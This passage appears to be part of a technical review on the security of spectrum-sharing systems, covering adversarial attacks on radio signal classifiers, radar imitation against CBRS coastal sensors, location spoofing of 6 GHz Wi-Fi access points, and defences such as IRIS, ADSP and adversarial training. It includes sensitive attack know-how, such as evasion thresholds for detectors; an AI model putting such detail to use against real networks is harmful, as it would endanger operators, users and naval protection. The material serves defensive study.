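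In live tests, the classifier missed the interference when attacked with a universal perturbation generated with a faster copy of the classifier. The base station therefore kept its fixed rate, more blocks failed and throughput fell. On an emulated network, Gajjar and colleagues also misled an rApp that switches off cells to save power. The attack made the rApp turn off two of six extra cells at a busy time, and throughput dropped.

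An attacker with a transmitter probably could not reproduce the spectrogram attack. The classifier takes colour images as input, and each colour normally stands for one signal strength. A perturbation that changes red, green and blue separately can create colours that no signal would produce. The attacker could change the counters more easily, but mostly for the worse, since interference can raise the error rate and lower the SNR but cannot improve either.

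### What access control and cryptography can protect

Because the perturbation enters after the measurement, ordinary computer security can stop it. The operator could let other applications read the spectrograms but not change them. The base station could also attach a message authentication code to each spectrogram it creates. If only the base station and the classifier held the key, the classifier could detect any later change.

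Open RAN specifications require applications to identify themselves before they use the shared data layer, but a malicious application may have a valid certificate. Gajjar and colleagues argue that such an application could pass the approval process and then exploit overly broad permissions. Some applications also have a legitimate reason to process data for other applications, and the operator has to trust their output.

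The same reasoning applies earlier in the network. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the radio unit turns the received signal into I/Q samples and sends them over a link called the fronthaul to another unit, which helps compute the counters. Cryptography can protect the samples on this link. Gajjar and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can disrupt 5G networks because integrity protection there is not mandatory.

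Authentication does not help if the perturbation arrives through the antenna, because the base station would authenticate an accurate record of the combined signal. Similarly, an access point might authenticate a position computed from counterfeit GPS signals. Moving the classifier closer to the antenna leaves fewer places to tamper with the data, but an attacker can still transmit a perturbation to the antenna.

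Read access to a network's performance data can also help an attacker. In over-the-air tests reported in *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* (Ganiyu, Ron and colleagues, 2025), an authorised user passed this data to a jammer, which transmitted only when there was traffic worth disrupting. One version caused nearly as much disruption as constant jamming with 27% less transmission time. Encrypting and mutually authenticating the data link did not prevent the attack because the attacker was an authorised user.

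The table compares the attacks on learned systems, including the LoRa fingerprinting study by Ma and colleagues, who added their perturbation at the classifier's input as a deliberate worst case for the defender. Powers are relative to the genuine signal, but they are not directly comparable because only the FIRE test measured a perturbation that had crossed a real radio path.

| Study | Sensor | Attacker's knowledge | Received power | Entry point | Result |
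|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, FIRE | Channel predictor | Full network; own channel estimated | About −13 dB | Antenna, over the air | SNR of prediction down 4.1 dB |
| Liu and colleagues, DLoc | Location finder | Full network; own channel known | About −3 dB | Recorded channels, in software | Median error up 0.71 m |
| Smailes and colleagues, jamming | Satellite fingerprinting | Full network | −40 to −30 dB | Recorded signals, offline, with cable or emulator in the loop | Half of genuine messages rejected |
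| Smailes and colleagues, spoofing | Satellite fingerprinting | Examples of genuine messages | Complete replayed message | Cable, with or without emulator | Equal error rate of 27% to 42% |
| Ma and colleagues | LoRa fingerprinting | Radio format only | −18 dB, in the processed data | Classifier input, in software | 81.7% of packets misidentified |
| Salmi and Bogucka, amplifier trigger | Modulation classifier | Training signals, labels and amplifier behaviour | Not given | Simulated transmitter; trigger added at receiver | About 95% given the chosen label |
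| Salmi and Bogucka, targeted position | Modulation classifier | Training data | −24 to −15 dB, in part of the signal | Simulated transmitter | 69% to 80% given the chosen label |
| Gajjar and colleagues | Interference classifier | Inputs and outputs | None; not a radio signal | Shared data layer | Accuracy down to 37% |

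## What deployed spectrum-sharing systems show

Laboratory attacks give little idea of how often deployed sensors make errors or how those errors affect the people who depend on them. Three systems in use offer some evidence. Wi-Fi access points at 5 GHz detect radar with their own receivers, mobile networks in the US 3.5 GHz band rely on separate sensors along the coast, and outdoor Wi-Fi at 6 GHz uses a database instead of sensing.

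### Wi-Fi and radar at 5 GHz

In most countries, Wi-Fi devices may use certain 5 GHz channels only if they give way to radar, under a rule called Dynamic Frequency Selection. An access point must listen for 60 seconds before it transmits on such a channel, and must leave quickly if it detects radar later. According to Cisco, the access point then stops sending data, announces the change, disconnects its users and picks another channel. If the new channel also requires radar avoidance, the access point must listen for another 60 seconds, so a single detection can cut users off for at least a minute.

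Some of these detections are false, triggered by energy that resembles radar but may come from a nearby phone or laptop. Cisco has improved its products' ability to tell the two apart but says it cannot eliminate every false detection. It advises operators of crowded networks to prepare for up to four false events per radio, but does not say over what period.

Cisco also considers it very difficult to determine afterwards whether a detection was false. Its rule of thumb is that when several access points share a channel, a radar detection is probably false if only one of them reports it and probably real if several report it at once. This may work well for accidental false detections, but a weak deliberate imitation that reached one access point would look like an ordinary false alarm, and a strong one that reached several would look like real radar. The sample log entries in Cisco's guidance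 give the time and frequency of a detection but no recording of the signal, so an engineer could not tell from them whether the radar was real.

Cisco's advice for limiting the damage works whatever the cause. It recommends having at least one channel without radar rules available throughout the building and using the radar channels only for extra capacity. US rules allow nine such channels, each 20 MHz wide, and European rules allow four. An access point on one of these channels does not have to leave when it receives a radar-like signal. With this setup, an attacker imitating radar could reduce the network's capacity but would need ordinary jamming to disconnect everyone.

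### Radar sensors along the US coast

The FCC adopted rules in 2015 for sharing the 3550–3700 MHz band as the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS). Naval radars and other incumbents have first claim, followed by companies that bought licences at auction and then by everyone else. Commercial base stations need permission from a Spectrum Access System, an automated coordinator run by a private company. Because ships move and the Navy does not publish their positions, dedicated sensors along the coast detect radar signals and alert the coordinators.

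*3.5 GHz ESC Sensor Test Apparatus Using Field-Measured Waveforms* (Caromi, Mink and colleagues, 2018) states that sensors must detect, within 60 seconds and with 99% probability, a federal radar signal that arrives at −89 dBm per megahertz or more, despite interference from commercial transmitters and from another type of radar.

A signal at that level is about a hundred times stronger than a good receiver's own noise, which is around −109 dBm per megahertz. In open space, a 30-milliwatt transmitter a kilometre away could produce −89 dBm at the sensor, and outdoor base stations in the band may radiate 50 watts. The sensor therefore cannot identify a radar by signal power and has to recognise the radar's pulses.

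Sanders (2017), in *Distinction Between Radar Declaration and Pulse Burst Detection*, divides this task into two steps. A sensor detects a burst of pulses each time the radar's beam sweeps past, and after one or more bursts the system declares that a radar is present. If the sensor detects each burst with probability p, independently of the others, and one burst is enough, the probability of a declaration after N bursts is

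P_declare = 1 − (1 − p)^N

One shipborne radar in the memorandum turns once every 3.9 seconds, so 15 bursts arrive within a minute. A sensor that detected only 27% of them would still meet the 99% requirement. An attacker would have to reduce the detection rate to about 4.5% per burst to have an even chance of hiding this radar for a minute, but could trigger a false declaration with one convincing false burst. Requiring three bursts for a declaration would make accidental alarms rarer, but the sensor would then need to detect about 46% of genuine bursts, and an attacker could still trigger a false declaration by sending three convincing false bursts.

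Modern radars steer their beams electronically and change frequency as they operate, so a monitoring station never receives two identical bursts from them. The sensor therefore cannot require an exact match to detect a radar, and an imperfect imitation may also trigger a detection.

Sanders explains that certification tests measure only the detection of bursts. Engineers calculate the probability of a declaration from that measurement, because confirming it directly to within one percentage point would take too much laboratory time. For research on these sensors, Caromi and colleagues built an apparatus that plays recorded naval radar from a signal generator, mixed with mobile signals and other interference. A sensor that passes such a test has detected a radar signal produced by laboratory equipment, so a good enough replay would trigger it in service too.

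After a detection, the coordinator activates a "dynamic protection area" on the radar's channel. According to NIST, the coordinator then moves commercial transmitters near that area to other frequencies, using a list calculated in advance to keep their combined interference within a limit set by the Department of Defense.

### The price of a cautious default

If a sensor cannot accurately determine whether a Navy radar is active, the system must automatically activate the protection area, according to the FCC's *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026). An attacker could therefore clear the channel by disabling a sensor or its data link, without imitating a radar.

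A storm can have the same effect. In July 2026, as Tropical Storm Bertha approached the Gulf coast, the coordinator Federated Wireless warned that power cuts to its sensors could activate seven protection areas. It estimated that this would affect about 60,000 commercial transmitters and might disconnect millions of customers, some of whom would need the service for emergency information. Federated had reason to emphasize the harm because it was arguing for an exemption, but the order contains no better estimate of what a widespread false alarm would do.

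The FCC granted the waiver, which let Federated treat the areas as inactive while its sensors were cut off, until 6 August at the latest. Federated still had to activate an area immediately if told to by the FCC, the military or the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages federal use of spectrum. The order cites 16 similar waivers since September 2022. Each one temporarily reverses the cautious default and makes the Navy's protection depend on someone notifying the operator.

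Neenan (2026) reports in *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* that Federated had about 85% of the market in June 2026 and that Google will stop coordinating the band in June 2027. If most of Google's customers move to Federated, an error in its system could affect nearly every commercial user in an area.

### Compromised sensors and secret ships

*Challenges and New Directions in Securing Spectrum Access Systems* (Shanghao Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) analyses the security of the 3.5 GHz system. (A different Shi simulated attacks on the sensing period.) Its section on sensors covers devices that an attacker already controls and uses to send false reports, but not false radio signals that reach honest sensors.

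In the strongest attack they describe, the attacker trains a copy of the algorithm that combines the sensors' reports, checks that the copy is accurate enough, and uses it to design small changes to the reports from the compromised sensors. In the experiment they cite, this attack succeeded up to 82% of the time. They report no trial on the coastal network, so the figure shows a weakness in a type of algorithm rather than a failure of the deployed system. The proposed defence limits how much any group of sensors can influence the decision.

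Other defences look for reports that do not fit a sensor's history, or lower a sensor's trust score when it disagrees with the final decision. Both could backfire if someone imitated a radar near one honest sensor. That sensor's report would differ from its neighbours' and from its own past reports, so the system might trust it less and later discount its detection of a real ship's radar.

Military secrecy restricts the more promising defences. Shi and colleagues explain that the sensors must detect a ship in an area without revealing exactly where it is. The industry's specification therefore bars highly directional antennas that could show where a signal comes from, and lets sensors report signal strength only in coarse steps. Sensors may keep recent measurements but no long-term record of radar signals. Direction-finding could help expose a transmitter on land imitating a ship, and a recording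 could help investigators afterwards, but both would also help locate Navy ships.

The specification also requires each sensor to detect intrusions into its software and hardware, but these checks would not reveal a false radar signal.

### Federal measurements in the 3.5 GHz band

A federal programme has been checking independently how well the sharing works. A US military communications agency requested and paid for it, according to NASCTN, the federal test network that runs the programme. The agency wanted to know how effectively commercial systems and military radars share the band. In August 2026, Sanders and Schumann (2026), in *NASCTN CBRS SEA High-Fidelity Data Products for ML-Based Signal Classification*, reported that the programme had collected more than 20 sensor-years of data. (This is Aric Sanders, not the Frank Sanders who wrote the 2017 memorandum.)

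The programme placed its own sensors around Norfolk, Virginia, and San Diego, California, and at Camp Pendleton, a Marine base where protection is always on. These sensors worked more than 95% of the time. The programme also took measurements while federal radars deliberately operated in the Norfolk and San Diego harbour areas. Sanders and Schumann state that the measurements corroborated the commercial network's response and covered the whole process of vacating the channel. They give no response times, missed detections or false alarms, so the result supports the claim that the system reacts to real radars but does not show how reliably.

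The routine data cannot fill that gap because each sensor monitors a 10 MHz channel for 4 seconds and returns to it about 90 seconds later. It therefore observes the channel less than 5% of the time and can miss a response that takes under a minute.

Sanders and Schumann also present two classifiers. The simpler one compares a channel's peak and average power with its median. It learned the usual ratios for noise and for commercial signals from a control site outside the sensor-controlled areas, and it labels anything else as a possible incumbent. This helps analysts find radar without examples of every type, but the classifier would give an imitation radar the same label as a genuine one.

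Commercial users say the sharing has worked. At a 2026 panel, a cable-industry representative said there had been no interference with the Navy, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *CBRS in 2026*. This is encouraging evidence about missed radars, though it comes from an interested party. It doesn't show how often commercial users left a channel unnecessarily.

### A database query at 6 GHz

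Outdoor Wi-Fi at 6 GHz relies on a coordination server instead of radio sensing to protect existing users of the band. The band, from 5.925 to 7.125 GHz, carries fixed microwave links for mobile networks, emergency services and electricity companies, and the FCC opened it to Wi-Fi in 2020. Before using the band, a standard-power access point, which can radiate up to 36 dBm (4 watts), must send its location and technical details to an Automated Frequency Coordination (AFC) server. The server looks up nearby existing users and calculates how much power the access point may use on each channel. These limits are meant to keep interference at every protected receiver at least 6 dB below the noise, and they are valid for 24 hours.

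This works well for links that stay in one place and appear in a database. But the server must rely on the location it receives, so an attacker can mislead it by falsifying that location instead of a channel measurement. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Threat Analysis and Practical Attacks on Automated Frequency Coordination Systems*, point out that the 3.5 GHz system uses professional installers, separate sensors and frequent contact with the coordinator. AFC uses none of these, which makes it cheap enough for mass-market Wi-Fi.

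Dong and colleagues tested access points from HPE Aruba, RUCKUS, Ubiquiti and ASUS. All four encrypted their connection to the server and obeyed the limits they received. The researchers still made each one report a false location, without breaking the encryption or tampering with the device. As with a signed sensor report, the secure channel protected the message in transit but did not ensure that it was true. False GPS signals worked against the Aruba and RUCKUS models. The Ubiquiti and ASUS models find their position from nearby Wi-Fi networks, so the researchers imitated those instead.

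In one test, the Aruba access point calculated its position as within about 10 metres of a false location in rural Texas. The server then authorised it to use every 6 GHz channel available to such devices in the United States at maximum power. None of the four products contacted the server again before its authorisation expired, even after the false signals stopped, so a few minutes of deception could have effects for up to a day. Clancy and Goergen's policy radio, by contrast, recovers once the false signal stops.

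Dong and colleagues confined their experiments to isolated equipment and estimated the harm by simulation. A single access point in Manhattan, transmitting at full power, could cause harmful interference to 17 nearby microwave receivers. If the correct limit were 10 dBm, transmitting at 36 dBm would raise the interference at a receiver from 6 dB below the noise to 20 dB above it, a 400-fold increase, although the paper gives 226. The real effect would depend on which channel the access point used and how much it transmitted.

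Deceiving the Wi-Fi location service was harder. In tests for five large US cities, an attacker had to imitate between 80 and 300 networks to outweigh 188 genuine ones. When the attacker imitated somewhat fewer, the service sometimes returned no location. The attacker often could not fake a rural location because the service had records of too few networks there, so the Wi-Fi method is less useful for obtaining the generous limits that the server gave in rural Texas.

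Attackers could also shut the access points down. When an access point reported a location in China, where the system does not operate, the server returned an empty list and the device immediately stopped transmitting at 6 GHz. False time information also prevented access points from getting permission to transmit. Three of the four products obtained the time over the internet without authentication, and all four used unprotected look-ups to find the server's address. Encryption and authentication would help with both problems.

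Dong and colleagues propose several defences against false locations:

| Defence | What has to change | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend service if an access point seems to move from its installed position | Cloud software | The recorded position must be right, and someone must update it after a real move |
| Compare GPS with Wi-Fi positioning | Access point software | Service may stop if either source is missing |
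| Check which direction the signals come from | Hardware and low-level software | Higher cost |
| Compare reports from neighbouring access points | Access point and cloud software | Needs several access points close together |
| Authenticate the positioning signals | Satellites or the Wi-Fi standard | Not feasible soon |

They recommend the first, known as geofencing, as the most cost-effective because access points seldom move. HPE Aruba told them it was discussing the feature. Geofencing would protect the incumbent by stopping a distant false location from producing excessive power, but the access point would lose its 6 GHz service, so an attacker could still disconnect Wi-Fi users. Checks against a second source could have the same effect.

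A central server can also become overloaded. When the researchers' own copy of an open-source AFC server received about 1,000 requests at once, many timed out. The researchers did not try this on commercial servers for ethical reasons.

### Accidents, demonstrations and attacks

These sources document accidental failures in everyday service, such as Wi-Fi devices mistaking other signals for radar and sensors losing contact in storms. Researchers demonstrated the false locations at 6 GHz on commercial products under controlled conditions. The threat of someone imitating a naval radar to a coastal sensor is still only inferred from how the sensors work.

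Cisco, the FCC, Shi and colleagues, Sanders and Schumann, and Dong and colleagues report no deliberate attack on any of the three deployed systems. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because they were not investigating past incidents and a successful attack could leave little trace. A Wi-Fi log would show only a radar detection, a coastal sensor keeps no long-term recording, and an AFC server would hold a properly authenticated request. Still, treating the accidents as disguised attacks would require further evidence, and ordinary radio signals adequately explain Cisco's false detections.

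### Incumbents that announce themselves

Government users could avoid the uncertainty of sensing by telling the coordinator when they need a channel. *Incumbent Informing Capability (IIC) for Time-Based Spectrum Sharing*, by DiFrancisco, Drocella and colleagues, describes NTIA's proposal for such a system. Federal users would enter the time, place and frequencies of their operations in a secure government system, in advance or just before transmitting. A radar might also send an automatic message when it switches on. The system would then notify the commercial coordinator which area to protect. NTIA suggests this system could replace the 3.5 GHz sensors.

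If the coordinator acted only on authenticated messages, an imitation radar would have no effect. An attacker would instead have to steal a user's credentials, break into the system or block its messages. The coordinator would still need a rule for what to do when the connection fails. If it protected every area, an attacker could shut out commercial users by cutting the link, but protecting none would leave the radars open to interference.

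Booking spectrum in advance could considerably reduce military secrecy. DiFrancisco and colleagues want the government to run the booking system to keep details of military operations from leaking to commercial companies. They expect it to need a secure network and perhaps new classification rules. Its records of past use would also be valuable to a spy. Commercial users already learn something whenever a sensor triggers protection, but only once a radar is transmitting. An advance booking could reveal where the military plans to operate.

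The other difficulty is coverage, because the proposal relies on some federal use being intermittent and suitable for scheduling. A warship's crew cannot book ahead when they have to switch on their radar unexpectedly, and an automatic message would require suitable equipment and a working link. A system that relies entirely on announcements would also miss a radar whose crew forgot to report it, which a coastal sensor can detect.

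Scheduled protection is already in use at places where planning is easier. Military test ranges and other designated sites schedule protection in the 3.5 GHz band through a portal called TARDyS3 (FCC, 2023). Ericsson, which makes mobile network equipment, dates the portal's deployment to January 2023 and describes it as a new challenge for commercial operators. The portal serves fixed inland sites, so its use there is little evidence of whether ships could do without sensors. According to the FCC (2023), however, a Hawaiian electricity company suggested portal scheduling around Hawaii until sensors could be deployed.

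A military coordination portal for the neighbouring 3450-3550 MHz band opened in January 2026, according to NTIA's *3450-3550 MHz*. Commercial licensees use it to coordinate with the military before they begin operating in certain areas. The portal provides a secure exchange between known parties, but it does not announce each radar use as it happens.

Informing has therefore supplemented the coastal sensors without replacing them. The sensors' detection duties were still in force in July 2026, since Federated would not otherwise have needed the FCC's storm waiver.

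Sensing may become more important in future bands. The Pentagon has chosen five teams to demonstrate faster sharing between military systems and commercial networks, mainly at 3.1–3.45 GHz. The trade site TeckNexus, in *Pentagon CIO backs national spectrum sharing demos*, expects the teams to combine several sensors with learned signal classifiers, and argues that the tests must include false and jammed sensor inputs.

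## Tests of detection and robust sensing

Most incumbents do not authenticate their signals, so a defence has to detect attacks by checking whether a measurement is plausible. It can compare the measurement with earlier ones, with those of other sensors, with what physics predicts for a known transmitter, or with the inputs the classifier normally receives. An attacker who knows which comparison the defence makes can try to pass it, or use it to discredit honest sensors. A test in which the attacker did not know about the defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence works. A test of false radio signals is also weak evidence if no false signal was transmitted, as is any test that does not measure how often the defence misjudges genuine signals.

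### Doubt, expiry and second opinions

In 2008 Clancy and Goergen advised designers to treat sensor values as noisy, let learned beliefs expire, and compare each radio's observations with those of other radios. They did not test this advice.

A radio can limit the effect of false readings by using the median of its power readings instead of the average. Suppose ten readings would all be 1, but an attacker raises three of them to 5. The average rises to 2.2, but the median stays at 1. The attacker has to transmit during at least five readings to change the median. The median also responds more slowly than the average to a real primary user, because the user's signal has to fill half the readings before the median changes.

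A radio that discards learned information after a time loses accurate information along with false information, and has to spend time retrying settings it had rightly rejected. Discarding information and retrying settings don't help against a false signal that never stops. Comparing measurements with other radios might help, because a false signal usually has the wrong strength in at least one location.

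### Checking signal strengths against a map

An attacker can easily match a distant television station's signal strength at one sensor, but not at several. Suppose the station is 50 kilometres from one sensor and 51 from another, while the attacker is 500 metres from the first and 1,500 metres from the second. If the path-loss exponent is 3, the station's signal is 0.3 dB weaker at the second sensor than at the first, and the attacker's is 14 dB weaker.

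Chen, Park and Reed used this difference in their 2008 defence against primary user emulation. Many sensors measure a signal's strength, and the system uses their readings to estimate where the signal comes from, then compares that estimate with the primary transmitter's known position. Min, Kim and Shin, in *Robust Cooperative Sensing via State Estimation in Cognitive Radio Networks*, object that this defence needs a separate, dense network of sensors and works only against emulation. The defence also requires the primary transmitter's position to be public, so it can't be used for Navy ships. An attacker with a directional antenna could distort the pattern of signal strengths used to estimate the position.

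Their own system, IRIS, uses the sensors a network already has and looks for any report that does not fit the others. It assumes that the base station knows where the primary transmitter and the sensors are. In decibels, sensor i should receive

P_i = P₀ + 10α · log₁₀(d₀/d_i) + w_i

where P₀ is the power at a reference distance d₀, α is the path-loss exponent, d_i is the distance from the primary transmitter, and w_i is measurement error. IRIS then works as follows:

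1. It finds the values of P₀ and α that best fit all N reports.
2. It subtracts the predicted strengths from the reported ones, divides each difference by the usual size of the error, and adds up the squares. For honest reports, this total averages N − 2.
3. If the square root of the total exceeds a threshold η, it discards the report that fits worst and returns to step 1.
4. Once the fit is good enough, or too few sensors remain, it uses the estimated P₀ to decide whether the primary user is transmitting.

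In simulations with 40 sensors, IRIS reliably detected a single report that was wrong by 2 dB or more. With 80 sensors, the error in the estimated power stayed below 5 dB until almost half the reports were false. According to the analysis, an attacker who knows the rule would have to control all but one of the sensors to change the estimate without worsening the fit at all, provided the sensors are at different distances from the transmitter.

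The setting behind the good results would also make IRIS discard honest reports, an effect the paper does not measure. For its tests with many false reports, the paper sets η to 2, so the squared total may not exceed 4. By the paper's formula, that total averages 78 for 80 honest sensors, so IRIS would start discarding honest reports in practically every round, even without an attacker.

The simulations also assume a measurement error of only 0.3 dB. Hills and buildings usually cause much larger differences, known as shadow fading, but the paper assumes that engineers can measure these at each sensor in advance. The error in the estimate grows almost in proportion to the measurement error. The main tests represent attacks as offsets added to reports and do not model a false signal's path. A false signal sent from the same direction as the television mast might fit the formula fairly well,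 because IRIS would attribute part of the difference to P₀ and α.

An earlier design, described by Min, Shin and Hu in *Attack-Tolerant Distributed Sensing for Dynamic Spectrum Access Networks*, uses shadow fading to check sensors' reports against each other. A hill that weakens a signal at one house usually weakens it next door too. In the paper's model, the correlation between two sensors' fading falls with distance d as e^(−d/150 m), so it is 0.72 at 50 metres. The system, called ADSP, groups nearby sensors into clusters and uses each report to calculate a plausible range for its neighbours' reports. It discards a report that falls outside more than 34% of the ranges calculated from its neighbours' reports, and gives less weight to unusual reports that remain.

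They simulated five clusters of six sensors, with two dishonest sensors in each cluster. ADSP prevented up to 99.2% of the false alarms that the dishonest sensors tried to cause. When the dishonest sensors tried to hide the primary user instead, ADSP detected it up to 97.4% as often as the honest sensors alone could have. Thirty clustered sensors detected a very weak signal 94% as often as thirty scattered ones.

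Small false changes to readings were harder to detect, and the filter often missed those of 0.3 dB or less. The primary signal in these simulations was 20 dB below the noise and raised a reading by only 0.04 dB, so a false increase of 0.3 dB adds about seven times as much power as the signal itself. The weighting reduced the effect of these small changes but did not remove it.

Min and colleagues left emulation out of these tests because they considered it relatively easy to detect, but ADSP's check might miss it. A false signal from a few kilometres away would raise all six readings in a cluster by similar amounts, so the readings would still be consistent with each other.

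### Making honest sensors look dishonest

A sensor's trust score falls when the sensor disagrees with the network's decision, but the score does not show why it disagreed. An attacker can exploit this by aiming a directional antenna at a few honest sensors until the network ignores them.

Suppose an attacker secretly controls 6 of a network's 20 sensors, all of which have reported accurately so far. The attacker beams false signals at 8 of the 14 honest sensors. The other 12 sensors, including the attacker's 6, report an idle channel and outvote the 8. Once the network has excluded those 8, the attacker controls half of the remaining sensors. If the beam instead covers most of the sensors, the network mistakes the false signal for a primary user and lowers its trust in the honest sensors outside the beam.

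A network could check the locations of disagreeing sensors before penalising them. Sensors in one beam form a compact group, while sensors sending false reports are more likely to be scattered. But an attacker who controls a group of neighbouring sensors could avoid the penalty, and a sparse network may have too few sensors in a beam to form a recognisable group.

An attacker who controls a few sensors can also train models of the rule that combines the sensors' reports, as in the strongest attack that Shanghao Shi and colleagues describe for the 3.5 GHz band. In *When Attackers Meet AI*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2019) assume that the attacker sees only the readings of the sensors they control and the decisions that the fusion centre must announce so that the radios know when to transmit. Between attacks, the dishonest sensors can behave normally to keep a good record.

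Luo and colleagues used recorded television signals and 20 sensors to test an attack that changes sensor reports in software, without transmitting a false signal. The attacker's models took about 500 rounds to settle. With 8 dishonest sensors, the attack then caused a wrong decision in 45% to 80% of rounds, depending on which of eight defences the fusion centre used. With 3 dishonest sensors, the average was 19%. With five, the rate was 43% when they were outdoors and 17% when they were indoors. An attacker who could only transmit signals would find it much harder to produce an exact reading at each sensor.

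The researchers' proposed defence estimates how often each small group of sensors could reverse the decision by changing its reports, and reduces the group's weight if that estimate exceeds a limit. The limit is lower for sensors whose readings no longer follow their training distribution. With 20 sensors, checking every group would take more than a million checks. Checking only groups of up to four takes 6,195, and the researchers found little benefit in checking larger ones.

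With 8 dishonest sensors, the defence reduced wrong decisions from 45% of rounds to 9.5%. Without an attack, it raised them only from 0.2% to 0.8%. The tests did not include an attacker who deliberately stayed below the limit. Someone could also exploit the defence by transmitting false signals at honest sensors, because a change in those sensors' readings would reduce their weight.

### Distance from the decision boundary

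When an attacker makes the smallest change that reverses a decision, the altered reports lie just past the boundary between "busy" and "idle", where honest reports seldom fall. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Spectrum Attacks via Distance to Decision Boundary Statistics*, built a detector that measures how far reports lie from this boundary.

The fusion centre's neural network receives one power reading from each sensor. Its boundary may be curved, so finding the nearest point on it can take a lot of computing. The detector saves time by choosing a direction from classical statistics. A likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the readings would be on a busy channel and on an idle one. For average powers, it reduces to a weighted sum of the readings, in which sensor j has the weight

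w_j = 1/μ_j(idle) − 1/μ_j(busy)

where μ_j is the sensor's usual reading in each state. A well-trained network should have a boundary close to that of this test, so the detector searches along the direction w:

1. Run the network on the readings x and note the decision.
2. If the decision is "idle", increase the readings along w, and if it is "busy", decrease them. Double the step until the decision changes.
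3. Run the network on the midpoint between x and the new point. Keep the half in which the decision changes, and repeat until that interval is no longer than 0.01.
4. Record the distance from x to the boundary.
5. After a set number of rounds, such as 25, compare the recorded distances with those from training. For every distance, calculate what share of each set lies below it, and let D be the largest gap between the two shares.
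6. With a training distances and b new ones, calculate p = 2 · exp(−2D² · ab/(a + b)). Raise an alarm if p is below 0.01.

(The paper's pseudocode tests the original readings instead of the midpoint in step 3. That would never find the boundary, so it is presumably a slip.)

Manipulated readings can lie unusually close to the decision boundary, as an example with two sensors shows. Both sensors usually read 1 on an idle channel. On a busy one, sensor A usually reads 1.5 and sensor B reads 3, so the test gives them weights of 1/3 and 2/3. If the test reports "busy" whenever that is the more probable explanation, it does so when the weighted sum exceeds ln 1.5 + ln 3, or about 1.50. Plotted as a point, a typical pair of idle readings is 0.68 from the boundary, and a typical busy pair is 1.34 from it. An attacker who controls sensor B can hide the busy channel by reporting 1.48 instead of 3,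 but the resulting pair is only 0.02 from the boundary.

Zhao and colleagues tested the detector on television signals recorded by 20 sensors, 7 of them dishonest. Its false alarm rate was below 1%, and its detection rate depended on how many rounds it compared and how many of those the attacker falsified. The second column of the table gives the smallest gap D that triggers an alarm, calculated from the formula for p using the paper's figure of 20,000 training examples.

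| Rounds compared | Gap needed for an alarm | Every round attacked | Half attacked | 30% attacked | 10% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.33 | 97.4% | 27.2% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 0.23 | 100% | 74.4% | 13.4% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 100% | 98.9% | 48.5% | 1.6% |
| 200 | 0.12 | 100% | 100% | 96.0% | 1.5% |

An attacker who falsifies 10% of rounds goes undetected because this shifts the distribution of distances by at most 0.10, too little to trigger an alarm even after 200 rounds (100 minutes at 30 seconds per round). The paper argues that rare attacks do little harm, but one wrong decision at the right moment may be enough for an attacker.

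An attacker who knew about the detector could try to push the readings farther past the boundary, to a distance typical of honest reports. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is generally infeasible because the attacker does not know the other sensors' readings or weights, but they did not test it. Their argument seems too strong, because the attack by Luo and colleagues predicted decisions well without that knowledge, and an attacker needs to match the usual distances only roughly. A strong imitation of a television station might also escape detection by producing the distances of an ordinary busy channel.

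### Training on attacked signals

Adversarial training tries to make the classifier itself harder to fool. The designer computes perturbations against the network, adds them to training signals, and trains the network again with the correct labels. If x is a clean signal, x* the perturbed version and y the true label, the new training loss gives both equal weight:

L_total = ½ · L(x, y) + ½ · L(x*, y)

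The designer has to choose how strong the training perturbations should be. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, found that training at one strength helped against similar strengths but could make the network perform worse than before at very different ones. Their defence therefore uses one network to estimate the perturbation's strength, choosing from four levels that include zero, and then passes the signal to a classifier trained for that level. The estimate was correct 72% of the time and within one level almost 97% of the time.

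The tests compared the original VT-CNN2, a small modulation classifier used in many earlier attacks, with the two-step version. The strongest gradient-sign perturbation cut the original network's accuracy to about 10%, while the two-step version stayed at about 60%. The "up to 50%" improvement in the paper's abstract is thus a gain of 50 percentage points. On clean signals with a high SNR, the two-step version was about 76% accurate, slightly below the original. The gap was larger at SNRs between −10 and 10 dB.

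The gain depended on the attack used in training. After training with gradient-sign perturbations, the defence improved accuracy by only 8% against DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. After training with DeepFool, it reached 57% against that attack. Two other defences did worse against gradient-sign attacks. A network that tries to remove perturbations had 50% accuracy against the weakest attack and about 10% against stronger ones. Averaging six classifiers gave nearly 50% against the weakest.

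According to the abstract, the attacker has perfect knowledge of the defender, but in the procedure the paper describes, the attacker steals the network before the defender retrains it. A better-informed attacker would compute new perturbations against the retrained classifiers, or try to make the first network choose the wrong classifier. All the signals and attacks were simulated.

Zhang and colleagues also found that high accuracy on clean signals does not imply robustness. They compared four networks that distinguish Wi-Fi, 4G and 5G signals. Without an attack, the best network was right 97% of the time and the others about 91%, but that network was the least accurate under all but the weakest attacks. Shifting a perturbation by a single sample weakened it considerably, so a receiver might benefit from starting its blocks at random moments. This would help less against universal perturbations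 that tolerate such shifts.

Adversarial training works less well on small networks, which is a further problem for small devices. Lu Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, compared two adversarially trained transformers, one large and one compact. (Wenhan Zhang, who designed the two-step defence, is a different researcher.) Transformers are networks that learn which parts of the input to weigh together. Under an attack 10 dB weaker than the noise, the large one classified 63.1% of signals correctly and the compact one 50.8%.

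Their remedy is distillation, in which a small network learns from a large one. Distillation usually trains the small network to reproduce the large one's outputs. This version also trains it to reproduce the large network's attention map, a table of how strongly each part of the signal influences the others, while both process attacked signals. The small network has 230,699 parameters, compared with 801,675 in the large one. The paper reports that this method outperformed five other training methods against attackers who knew the network. This is a stronger test than using attacks computed before retraining, but the researchers ran only two kinds of attack.

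### A classical test beside the network

A radio can also run a likelihood-ratio test alongside its neural network. If the test detects a signal but the network classifies the input as noise, the radio can hold off transmitting or take another measurement.

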